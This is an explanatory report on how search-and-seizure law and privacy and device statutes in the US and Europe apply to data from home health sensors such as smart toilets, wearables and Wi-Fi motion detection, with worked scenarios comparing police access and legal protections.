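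The purpose of a search also decided two cases about urine tests. *Skinner* (1989) upheld warrantless drug tests of railway workers after accidents because the aim was safety. The Court still treated the tests as searches, noting that urine can show whether someone is pregnant, epileptic or diabetic. In *Ferguson v. Charleston* (2001), a public hospital had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and reported positive results to police, who arrested 30 women. The Court ruled that the hospital needed a warrant or the patients' informed consent because the immediate purpose of the tests was to gather evidence for the police.

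These rulings would cover a toilet that a public hospital or a police force installed to look for drugs. They apply much less clearly to one that the user bought. Legal protection for sewage is also uncertain, because the Court held in 1988 that people have no protected privacy in rubbish they leave at the kerb. A prosecutor might argue that the same rule applies to sewage, though people can't choose to keep sewage in their homes.

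### What *Chatrie* changes

*Chatrie v. United States* (2026) is the U.S. Supreme Court's most important ruling so far on data that companies hold. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. Nearly four weeks later, police still had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which required Google to search its stored location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google gave police records for 19 users without their names. Police narrowed the list to nine users and then three, and Google supplied those three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

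The government argued that no search had taken place, because police obtained only two hours of data and Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's Location History. Six of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, held that the length of time doesn't matter when police can pick any two hours from a complete record. She also held that people who use their phones in the ordinary way do not share their movements with Google "in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it."

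The ruling covers only phone location data, but much of its reasoning applies at least as well to sensors in the home. Kagan relied on a 1984 case in which officers tracked a radio beacon into a house. The Court treated this as a search because it could show whether an object or a person was there at a particular time, as a Wi-Fi motion log does. She also compared Location History to emails and photographs, which users regard as their own even when a company stores them. Many people would regard a record of their bowel movements the same way.

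In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) draw a two-part test from the opinion and think it covers health logs. The two parts are whether the data are highly sensitive, and whether the customer shared them for the company's own use or only because the service needs them to work. On this reading, the Constitution would protect a month of toilet data that the maker stores for its app. It might not protect exercise data that someone sends to a life insurer in return for a discount, because the data are shared for the insurer's own use. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, Solove (2026) finds three separate grounds for protection in the ruling: the type of data, the method of surveillance, and how much of a person's life the data cover.

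Both readings go further than the Court did. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, pointed out that the majority had left the bank-records ruling in place and had not explained why location deserves more protection than purchases or web searches. Lower courts had already disagreed about such data. According to Fallon, a lawyer who compares the cases, Pennsylvania's highest court found in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. The majority also relied heavily on how central phones have become to daily life, and a smart toilet is easier to live without than a phone.

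Another weakness is the reliance on what users are told. Kagan gave weight to the absence of any mention in Google's prompt that the company might give the data to the government. A maker that states this clearly during set-up would give prosecutors a better argument that its customers had accepted the risk. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for a different reason, treated the data as Chatrie's property, partly because Google's terms called them "your" information and let him edit and delete them. Under that approach, a company's terms could strengthen or weaken its customers' constitutional rights.

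Bystanders may get the least protection. The Court has protected overnight guests in other people's homes, but in 1998 it refused to protect men who had visited a flat for a few hours to package cocaine. A cleaner recorded by a radar during a two-hour shift might therefore have no right to challenge a search of the data. Under Gorsuch's approach, the data would probably belong to the account holder.

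A defendant who wins the constitutional argument may still fail to keep the evidence out of court. US judges usually admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant later proves defective. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that Chatrie will lose because of this good-faith exception, so the ruling will matter mainly for later investigations.

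### If police want a month of data

Suppose police suspect a man of attacking someone in his home one night in March. They want all of that month's records from his smart toilet and from the motion detection on his router. They can seek these records from the companies or from him.

| Route | What police would probably need | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Order the maker to produce the records | A warrant naming the account, dates and types of data | Whether *Chatrie* covers toilet and motion data, and whether a month is too broad |
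| Ask the maker to volunteer them | No warrant, if the law leaves the maker free to agree | Whether a maker that agrees is acting for the police |
| Buy them from a data broker | Money | Whether paying removes the need for a warrant |
| Search the owner's phone or the device | A warrant | Whether police can make him unlock it |
| Ask the owner | His voluntary consent | Whether he can consent for others in the home |

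Before *Chatrie*, police might have tried to subpoena the maker, which often requires no judge's approval in advance. Careful officers will now get a warrant, because a judge might otherwise exclude the evidence. They would need to explain why the records are likely to help. That is easy for the motion log on the night of the attack, but harder for the other 30 nights and for images of his stool. *Chatrie* does not change the rule that police may act without a warrant in an emergency, such as a search for a missing person.

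The law is less clear when police make a request that the maker is free to refuse. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so a company that volunteers evidence does not violate it. But Gorsuch noted, citing *Skinner*, that a company that searches as an agent of the government counts as the government. Laperruque and Ringrose think *Chatrie* also weakens the argument that police can buy protected data without a warrant, while Solove's answer is "Maybe".

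When police go to the owner for the data, he learns of the search, which he may not if they take the first route. Police have needed a warrant to search an arrested person's phone since *Riley v. California* (2014). If the phone is locked, the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination may let the owner withhold the passcode, though state courts disagree. Federal appeals courts have also reached different results on fingerprints. In 2024 one allowed police to use a man's thumb to unlock his phone, and in 2025 another held that making a man unlock his phone with his thumb had violated his rights.

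A suspect could also agree to give police the log from his home sensor, perhaps because he expects it to clear him. If he lives with a partner, the log also records her movements. Courts have long let one resident consent to a search of shared rooms, unless another resident is present and objects. Nobody has settled how that rule applies to a shared sensor whose data are stored in one person's account.

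Police without a suspect might ask an internet provider which homes near a crime had someone moving around at 3 a.m. This would be a reverse search, which starts with a place or an activity and looks for the people. Such requests can become common quickly once the data exist. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The Court left open whether a geofence warrant can ever be specific enough. Cushing, in *3rd party doctrine*, reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi upheld the rejection of warrants for "tower dumps", lists of every phone that connected to a cell tower. A request for every household on a street that was awake at a given time would raise the same objection.

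### What companies promise and report

Under its terms for WiFi Motion, Comcast can pass on what the feature records without telling the customer again. It can do so to help with police investigations and related proceedings, in disputes to which it is a party, and when it receives a subpoena or court order. As written, the terms do not require a warrant for disclosures connected to a law enforcement investigation or proceeding. They are not evidence that Comcast has given motion data to police, and other laws may forbid some of the disclosures they allow.

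Amazon, Apple and Google publish counts of government requests, but they mostly count by account or by legal process, so readers cannot tell how many requests concerned a watch or a speaker. More specific figures have tended to come out under political pressure. In July 2022, in reply to questions from Senator Ed Markey, Amazon said its Ring camera business had given police footage without the owner's consent 11 times that year, in what it judged to be emergencies.

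A company can protect users' data better by not holding it in readable form. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Apple cannot read Health data in iCloud if the user has turned on two-factor authentication, because the data is then end-to-end encrypted. A toilet maker that analysed images on the device and kept no copy would also have nothing to give police. They would have to go to the owner, who could at least hire a lawyer.

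### Pregnancy and drug use

An inference that someone is pregnant or uses drugs can lead to a criminal investigation. About a dozen US states ban nearly all abortions. Most of these laws punish providers, not patients, but prosecutors have charged patients under other laws. In 2022, Nebraska police used a warrant to get Facebook messages in which a mother and her teenage daughter discussed abortion pills, and both were later jailed.

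In 2023 police in Ohio charged Brittany Watts with abuse of a corpse after she miscarried into her toilet at home. A grand jury later declined to indict her. A camera in the toilet bowl would have recorded the miscarriage in time-stamped pictures. Pregnancy Justice, an advocacy group, counted 412 pregnancy-related prosecutions in the two years after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022. Most involved alleged drug use.

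The best-known cases relied on messages, medical staff and physical evidence, and body sensors have not played a notable part. In general use, only one in seven of the wearers Apple's model flagged as pregnant would be pregnant, so a flag is far too weak to prove pregnancy at trial. But an investigator might still use flags to choose whom to question. Weekly scores that rose for two months and then fell could look suspicious whether the cause was an abortion, a miscarriage or an error.

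Drug use is harder to infer from a watch, and no toilet on sale is known to test for it. The danger would grow if a toilet maker added drug-test strips for a medical reason, such as helping people in treatment. *Ferguson* would stop a public hospital from running those tests for the police, but it would not clearly stop police from using a warrant to get results that a private company had already stored.

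### Whether an inference can be evidence

Dabate's lawyers argued that the prosecution's expert, Keith Diaz of Columbia University, could not explain the secret algorithm that turns a Fitbit's motion signals into steps. The Connecticut Supreme Court held that he didn't have to. Connecticut courts, like federal courts, ask whether a scientific method is reliable, considering factors such as testing, peer review, the error rate and acceptance by other scientists. Diaz had tested the same model of Fitbit, though not Connie Dabate's own device, in a published study and found it very accurate at counting steps. He testified that it works best on the hip, where she wore hers. In the Burch case, Wisconsin's highest court upheld the use of Detrie's step counts without any expert testimony.

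This reasoning works for steps because anyone can check the algorithm by walking and counting. It is harder to apply to a claim that someone took cocaine. The smartwatch study of cocaine covered too few drug-free days to measure the method's false-positive rate. Nobody can repeat the test later, because the drug has left the body. If the maker has since updated its model, the version that produced the claim may no longer exist. A court that applied Connecticut's factors seriously should exclude such an inference, no matter who explained it.

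In August 2025 a federal rules committee published a draft Rule 707 for public comment. It would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The draft exempts "simple scientific instruments". A thermometer would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether a watch that estimates sleep stages from pulse and movement would.

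Admissible evidence can also be weak. Suppose prosecutors say that a man left his bedroom between 1 and 3 a.m. to commit a crime, and the motion log shows movement in his hall during those hours. How much this should count against him depends on how often the hall is busy at that time anyway:

likelihood ratio = probability of movement if he did it / probability of movement if he did not

If the defendant is guilty, movement in the home during the hours in question is nearly certain. The strength of that evidence depends on how often someone in the home gets up during those hours anyway. If it happens on 12 nights out of 30, movement is 2.5 times (1 / 0.4) as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, and a juror who had put the probability of guilt at 50% should raise it to 71%. If it happens on one night in 30, the ratio is 30 and the probability is 97%. The defence may therefore need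 the whole month of data, even where the prosecution's warrant properly covers only one night.

An inference that no court would admit as evidence can still do harm earlier, because police can cite it when they apply for a warrant, which requires only a fair probability of finding evidence. The Supreme Court has never defined that standard as a percentage, so it is unclear whether a model that is right one time in seven would meet it. A judge who reads "the device detected pregnancy" may not think to ask how often the model is right.

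### A German comparison

German law also lets police use data from the body. In 2018 a court in Freiburg convicted Hussein Khavari of murdering a student and sentenced him to life in prison. His iPhone's health app had recorded two periods of stair climbing, which investigators linked to him dragging her down a riverbank and climbing back up. To test this, an officer of similar build repeated the movements with a phone, and the app recorded them the same way. Nobody had directly tested the inference from Compton's pacemaker data.

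Germany, unlike the United States, treats a core of private life as beyond the reach of any warrant. Its Constitutional Court ruled in 2004 that the state may not intrude on this core even to investigate very serious crimes. Intimate talk with a spouse usually falls inside the core, but plans for a crime do not. Police may bug a home only for listed offences and with the approval of a panel of judges. If a conversation enters the core, they must stop listening and delete what they recorded of that part, which may not be used as evidence.

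The rule only partly fits sensors. Officers can stop listening to a conversation, but a bedroom radar records sleep, sex and an intruder's footsteps in one signal. The strictest provisions cover secret police surveillance, while ordinary seizure rules apply to recordings that a company or owner already has. It is unclear how much of a toilet's sensor log a German court would place in the core. In 2024, the European Union's highest court held that police generally need approval from a court or an independent authority before reading data on a phone, except in urgent cases.

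### Warrants or outright limits

Police have a strong case for access under a warrant when they investigate violent crime. The victim is often the only witness to an attack at home, and sensor data can provide evidence that doesn't depend on either side's honesty. Without the Fitbits, Dabate's story would have been harder to disprove, and Detrie might have remained a suspect for longer. A judge has to approve each search, and a law that barred police from obtaining home sensor data would protect abusers as well as innocent people.

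Solove does not think warrants are enough protection in the digital age. A judge deciding whether to issue one considers whether the search is likely to find evidence, but not usually whether it will frighten other people away from medical care. *Ferguson* involved that danger, since pregnant women who expect their drug test results to reach the police may avoid the clinic. Someone with an opioid problem might likewise take off a watch that could have called for help during an overdose.

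US federal rules already forbid the use of records from drug treatment programmes to investigate or prosecute a patient, unless the patient consents or a court makes a special order under strict conditions. Congress reasoned that people would not seek treatment if their records could be used to convict them. A similar rule could stop prosecutors from using data from a health sensor against its user in cases about pregnancy or personal drug use, while still allowing them to seek a motion log in a murder case.

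A rule limiting how police and courts use this data would have to restrict the purpose of a search as well as the type of data, since an investigator could infer a pregnancy even from an ordinary motion log.

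## Which privacy and device laws apply, and what they leave out

Constitutional limits on searches restrain the police. A company that keeps readings from a watch or a toilet has to follow privacy statutes and, if its product counts as a medical device, device rules. Each of these laws applies only under certain conditions, such as the type of company, the type of data or the seller's claims, and many home sensors don't meet them.

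### HIPAA and the Federal Trade Commission

Whether the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US medical privacy law, covers health data depends on who holds the data. It applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the firms that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for any of them. The maker of a watch sold in a shop is usually none of these. If the wearer sends a month of pulse readings to a cardiologist, HIPAA protects the cardiologist's copy but not the maker's. If a hospital hires the maker to monitor its patients, HIPAA covers the data the maker handles for the hospital.

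The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, partly fills this gap with its Health Breach Notification Rule, which applies to companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records. These are electronic records that can draw on several sources and are managed mainly for the person they describe. An app that combines a watch's pulse readings with the phone's location would probably qualify. A 2024 amendment clarified that a breach includes a company disclosing data without the user's permission, as well as theft. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, when GoodRx, a drug discount service that had shared health data with advertisers, agreed to pay $1.5 million. The rule mainly requires companies to notify people after a breach, and does not limit what companies collect or infer.

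The FTC can also act against deceptive claims. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption for meetings while holding keys that could unlock them. Kohler also advertised its toilet camera as using "end-to-end encryption", and removed the phrase from the product page after press coverage, according to Today's General Counsel's *Kohler Facing Toilet Bowl Camera Privacy Claims* (2026). A deception case needs a misleading statement or omission, so it is harder to bring one against a maker that clearly discloses that it will study users' pictures and draw new inferences from them. The FTC could still challenge the practice as unfair if it showed substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid.

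The FTC can order companies to delete trained models as well as recordings. A 2023 settlement required Ring to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully.

### Washington's law on health inferences

Washington State's My Health My Data Act has applied to larger companies since March 2024. Its coverage depends on the kind of data rather than on who holds it. The definitions in Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010* include vital signs, symptoms, bodily functions, and gait patterns that contain identifying information. They also include health information that a company derives from other data, for instance by machine learning.

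*Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025), a guide from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, gives examples of what counts as health data. An app that tracks digestion collects health data, but a record that someone bought toilet paper does not qualify. A shop creates health data when it uses purchases to calculate a customer's chance of being pregnant, but the purchases are not covered if nobody uses them to infer anyone's health.

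Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 19.373 RCW* (2023) defines "collect" to include inferring and deriving, which addresses Nissenbaum's point that raw signals have no meaning until someone analyses them. A log of hallway movement may be ordinary data until a company uses it to infer that a resident has prostate trouble. Under this definition, running a new prediction head on old recordings is a new act of collection. The company then needs the person's consent for that specific purpose, unless the inference is necessary for a product the person requested. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

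The act also requires anyone selling health data to have a signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year. However, a transfer in a merger or bankruptcy does not count as a sale, so a company that bought a failed sensor maker could receive its recordings without those signatures, though it would have to follow the act from then on. Research in the public interest is exempt if an independent ethics board oversees it. This exemption could cover studies like the one that found early signs of Parkinson's disease in UK Biobank data.

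The act covers only health, so it does not apply to inferences about whether someone has a job, which SensorFM was best at making. It also excludes anyone "acting in an employment context", which probably leaves out a cleaner or paid carer whom a sensor records at work.

Both the attorney general and private citizens can enforce the act, but private citizens must show that the violation injured their business or property, according to Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025). Someone whose only injury is humiliation that a company has pictures of their stool may therefore have no claim. The lawsuit Orrick describes, filed against Amazon in February 2025, concerns data collected through phone apps. Another, described in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Cannabis Retailer Sued Under My Health My Data Act* (2025), alleges that a shop shared customers' purchases with Google.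 Neither case will directly show how the act applies to a sensor in the home.

### Illinois's list of identifiers

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry (Illinois General Assembly, *740 ILCS 14/10*). The list is closed and does not include gait, heartbeat or breathing, and the definition excludes photographs.

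A company whose smart speaker learns the voices of a household therefore needs a written release from each person. Under this law, it would not need one for a router that recognised people by how they disturb its Wi-Fi signal, as in the BFId experiment, or for a toilet that used Stanford's "analprint". The toilet's fingerprint reader would be covered if the company collected the prints. A voice model that estimates someone's risk of Parkinson's disease may also fall outside the act if it never creates a voiceprint.

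The Illinois act gives unusually strong protection to the identifiers it lists. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people can sue without proving harm beyond the violation itself. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and since 2024 repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. Workers can also sue. Individuals can get compensation much more easily under the Illinois act than under Washington's law, though Washington protects far more kinds of data.

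### New York's bill and other proposals

New York nearly enacted a stricter law than Washington's. Its legislature passed the New York Health Information Privacy Act in January 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December. Hochul called the bill well-intentioned but objected that its broad scope would leave businesses and consumers unsure what it covered, according to a memo quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *New York governor vetoes health information privacy act*. The bill's sponsors, Krueger and Rosenthal (2025), replied in *Statement From Senator Liz Krueger And Assemblymember Linda Rosenthal On Governor's Veto* that people wrongly believe HIPAA protects this data.

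Lawmakers introduced a revised bill, S9269, in February 2026. Morrison Foerster's *NYHIPA Returns in 2026* (2026) compares it with the earlier version. The earlier bill made companies wait 24 hours after someone opened an account before asking for permission to use their health data, and allowed penalties of up to 20% of a company's revenue from New York consumers. The revised bill drops both provisions, but bars companies from asking again within nine months of a refusal. It keeps the central rule that a company may process health information only with a separate authorisation or if the processing is "strictly necessary" for a listed purpose.

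One of those purposes, added in 2026, is developing or improving a product the customer requested. A toilet company might argue that this lets it train new models on customers' pictures without asking them. Nixon Peabody's *New York renews push to enact Consumer Health Information Privacy Act* (2026) notes that the permitted internal operations exclude research, advertising and marketing, so the argument would be weaker for a model used in a different product.

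The bill covers health inferences made by machine learning and protects anyone physically present in New York, including guests. Like Washington's act, it leaves out employment-related information. It also exempts activities that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, which could make protection depend on whether a product counts as a medical device.

The Senate approved the revised bill 48 to 13 and the Assembly 96 to 45, according to O'Donnell & Associates' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026). The civil liberties group NYCLU welcomed its passage in early June in *State Legislature Passes New York Health Information Privacy Act*. The bill then needed Hochul's signature, and in late July Nixon Peabody was still describing what it would do if enacted.

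Other states have adopted narrower rules. Since July 2025, Virginia has barred companies from obtaining or sharing reproductive and sexual health information without consent, and it lets individuals sue violators. In Congress, Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act in November 2025 to extend protections like HIPAA's to data from apps and wearables. The My Body, My Data Act, reintroduced the same year, would limit companies to the reproductive health data they need to provide a service. Neither bill seems to have become law.

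### Wellness products and medical devices

Whether US device law covers a product depends mainly on its intended use, which the FDA judges from the product's design and the seller's claims. A product intended to diagnose or treat disease is a medical device, and the maker of a new type usually needs FDA permission to sell it. In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce device rules for other low-risk wellness products.

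A dispute over WHOOP's fitness bands shows that the line between wellness features and medical devices can move. WHOOP marketed its daily blood pressure estimates as a wellness feature. In July 2025 the FDA objected in its *Warning Letter* (2025) that blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing hypertension, regardless of disclaimers. It pointed to a colour-coded gauge showing a target range, and warned that a falsely low reading could reassure someone who needed treatment. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, noted that the letter came less than a month after Kennedy urged all Americans to use wearables. WHOOP refused to disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

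Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance published on 6 January 2026, a non-invasive wearable that estimates blood pressure, blood glucose or blood oxygen can now count as a wellness product. It must not refer to a disease or a diagnostic threshold, guide treatment, or claim medical accuracy. If its numbers look like clinical ones, the maker must have validated them, though its own testing can be enough.

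Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) calls this a departure from the FDA's position on blood pressure, but an FDA official told industry in a webinar that the policy's basic tenets had not changed. Covington's reading fits the FDA's later decision on WHOOP. In June 2026, the agency wrote in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it would not enforce device requirements against WHOOP's feature, citing both the new guidance and changes the company had made. The risk of false reassurance remained, although WHOOP's changes may have reduced it.

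The guidance also allows a wellness product to notify users that seeing a health professional may be helpful, as long as the notification does not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. Apple's alert names hypertension, so it needed FDA clearance, and Apple published its sensitivity and specificity. A rival could give a vaguer warning based on a similar signal without publishing either figure, and the wearer would have no way to estimate how likely the warning was to be right. The FDA cautions that a product's inclusion under the policy does not show that it is safe or effective.

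Toilet cameras that track hydration and bowel habits probably qualify as wellness products. Kohler's detection of "potential signs of blood" is closer to the boundary with medical devices because, although blood in stool is not itself a disease, people look for it mainly to check for disease.

Device law focuses on what a product is for, so it barely addresses inferences the user never sees. A watch company that predicted depression and used the result only to choose advertisements would not be offering a diagnosis. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products. The guidance also does not cover privacy. One of the FDA's examples of software that is not a medical device records what someone eats and alerts a family member to unhealthy choices. Such software could help a family member care for someone or control them.

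### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to nearly any organisation that handles personal data. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care or research with safeguards. It treats biometric data as sensitive only when an organisation processes them to identify someone uniquely.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9 broadly. In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put officials' declarations online, including their partners' names. The Court held that publishing a partner's name counted as processing sensitive data because readers could deduce sexual orientation from it. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that Article 9's prohibition applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. In October 2024 it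 ruled that data from a German pharmacy's online orders were health data, even though customers might have bought the medicines for someone else.

On this reasoning, a watch company that predicts diabetes is processing health data even if the prediction is wrong. It is less clear whether Article 9 covers the stored pulse recording before anyone makes a prediction from it. If the possibility of a prediction were enough, nearly every home sensor log would be health data, as Solove warned.

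Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Health is not on the list, so the ban does not cover a model that infers Parkinson's disease from someone's walk. Such a model may be "high-risk", a category that includes biometric systems that infer sensitive traits but are not banned, as well as many medical devices. The Act sets duties for high-risk systems on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. These were due to begin in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

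That delay is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. A separate bill in the package would amend the GDPR so that data would no longer count as personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation could. The GDPR might then not apply to a research company with unnamed gait recordings, even though it would still apply to a watch maker with named recordings of the same people. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject this change. The bill would also allow some sensitive data to remain in AI training sets if developers had tried to keep them out. A leaked draft had gone further and limited Article 9 to data that reveal health directly. That would have undone much of the Court's rulings on deduced information, but the Commission left it out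 of its proposal. When negotiators agreed on the AI delay in May, the GDPR changes were still under discussion.

The European Health Data Space, a regulation that took effect in 2025, will require makers of wellness apps to share certain health data with researchers, companies and public bodies that get a permit, starting in March 2029. The smallest firms are generally exempt. Permit holders will work on a secure system and may not take personal records out of it. They may not use the data for advertising or for decisions that harm people, such as raising an insurance premium or refusing someone a job. People can opt out, but guests who do not know that a sensor recorded them will have no reason to do so.

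| Law | Who is protected | Which data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Patients and members of health plans | Records held by providers, insurers and their contractors | Government penalties |
| FTC health breach rule | People with a personal health record outside HIPAA | Identifiable health data in that record | Notice of a breach, government penalties |
| Washington | Residents and anyone whose health data a company collects there, except at work | Health data, including inferences and identifying gait | Action by the attorney general, or a lawsuit over injury to business or property |
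| Illinois | Anyone whose identifiers a company collects there, including workers | Fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of eyes, hands or faces | Lawsuit for $1,000 or $5,000 |
| Texas privacy act | Residents, except at work | Personal data, with consent required for health diagnoses and identifying biometrics | Action by the attorney general, up to $7,500 per violation |
| New York bill | Residents and anyone present in the state | Health data, including inferences | Action by the attorney general, up to $15,000 per violation |
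| GDPR | Anyone whose data an organisation covered by it handles | Personal data, with stricter rules for health | Complaint, compensation, and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### One toilet camera in three places

Suppose a toilet camera starts automatically, sends its pictures to the maker and files them all under the owner's account. The owner has given separate, explicit consent to an analysis of gut health. A friend staying for a weekend does not know about the camera. Six months later, the maker runs a new prediction head on the stored pictures to look for constipation that might indicate opioid use.

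**Washington.** The pictures record a bodily function, so they are health data. The owner consented to the gut analysis, but the search for opioid use needs separate consent. The act also protects the friend, even if the friend is visiting from Oregon. The friend did not consent or request the product, so the maker seems to have broken the law when it took the first picture of the friend.

The act covers only data that a company could reasonably link to a particular person, and the maker could argue that nothing links the pictures to the friend because they are filed under someone else's name. The friend has a right to have data deleted and cannot be required to open an account first. But the maker may refuse a request if it cannot verify who is asking, and a guest would struggle to prove which pictures are theirs. To sue, the friend would need an injury to business or property, though the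 attorney general could sue without one.

**Texas.** The state's privacy act requires consent for data that reveal a health "diagnosis". A picture of a toilet bowl probably does not reveal one, so the maker could collect it from both people under general rules on notice and necessity. A prediction of opioid addiction comes closer to a diagnosis. The maker may also need consent for the prediction because its purpose is new and has little to do with gut health. The act protects only Texas residents, so the friend has no rights under it if they live in Oklahoma. The attorney general has to give the maker 30 days to fix a violation of the act before suing, and neither the owner nor the friend can sue under it. Texas also has a biometric law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but its list of covered identifiers is much like Illinois's and does not include pictures of stool.

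In Germany, the pictures are health data under the GDPR, and the owner's consent cannot cover the friend. The maker would need another exception under Article 9 to process the friend's pictures, and none obviously fits. It would also need new consent from the owner for the opioid analysis. If the model flags the owner because of the friend's pictures, the false result is still health data about the owner, who can demand its correction.

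Both could complain to a data protection authority for free, or sue for compensation, including for distress. In a 2024 case about leaked Facebook data, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of personal data can itself be harm, and suggested that about €100 would be reasonable compensation. The friend would still have to help the maker find the right pictures, perhaps by giving the dates of the visit.

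These privacy laws restrict the device's owner less than its maker. The GDPR generally does not apply to what people do at home for purely personal reasons, and the American privacy acts in this example regulate businesses. Criminal laws against secret filming might apply to an owner who set out to photograph a guest's body, but they fit poorly when the owner forgot to mention a camera that points into the toilet bowl.

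Germany gives the friend the most rights and Texas the fewest, but in all three places the friend has to learn about the camera before using any of those rights.

### Closing the gaps

Lawmakers could close some gaps by borrowing from one another's laws. Illinois and Texas could replace their lists of identifiers with a definition like Washington's, which covers any measurement of the body or behaviour that identifies someone. Washington could adopt fixed damages like those in Illinois, so that a guest would not need to prove a financial loss. Washington and New York could protect domestic workers in the homes where they work.

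Health laws will not cover inferences about work, income or religion, however broadly courts read the word "health", so these inferences need a different solution. A legislature could apply Washington's rule on inferences to any sensitive trait. Wachter and Mittelstadt's right to reasonable inferences would add a duty to justify the inference and show that it is accurate. A third model, found in the European Health Data Space, forbids particular decisions regardless of who holds the data. For example, a ban on using home sensor data to set insurance premiums would protect people whether the insurer inferred dementia, poverty or a trait no one had anticipated.

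A law could protect guests by requiring bathroom and bedroom sensors to stay off until a user starts a session, as Dekoda's does. Fall detectors would need an exception, since someone who has fallen may be unable to start one. The law could instead require devices to delete every recording that does not match a consenting resident, but a device would then have to identify each person to determine which recordings to delete.

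The usual objection is that strict rules would slow useful products. Writing for the Business Council, a New York employers' group, Mulligan (2025) argued in *Reject N.Y. Health Information Privacy Act* that the first bill would raise costs and limit what consumers could get. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, said it would disrupt everyday services that few people think of as health care. The Business Council's *S.9269 (Krueger) / A.10357 (Rosenthal)* (2026) still calls the revised framework unworkable, though the sponsors had removed the 24-hour wait.

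These groups represent companies that would have to comply, but independent evidence supports part of their case. In a 2022 study of Google's app store, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones. The study covered apps of every kind, so it does not show how many useful health products Europe lost. Companies have also withheld features from places with strict laws, as Google has done by not offering face recognition on its Nest cameras in Illinois. Residents there lose a convenience, but their visitors avoid a face scan they never agreed to.

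How much a rule burdens companies depends on what it requires. Requiring new authorisation before every software improvement could burden a small company that makes fall detectors, and some of its users might be unable to respond to the request. Keeping insurers away from the data would barely affect that company unless it planned to sell to them. A company that has properly tested a health notification should also find it easy to publish the error rates, since it would already have them.
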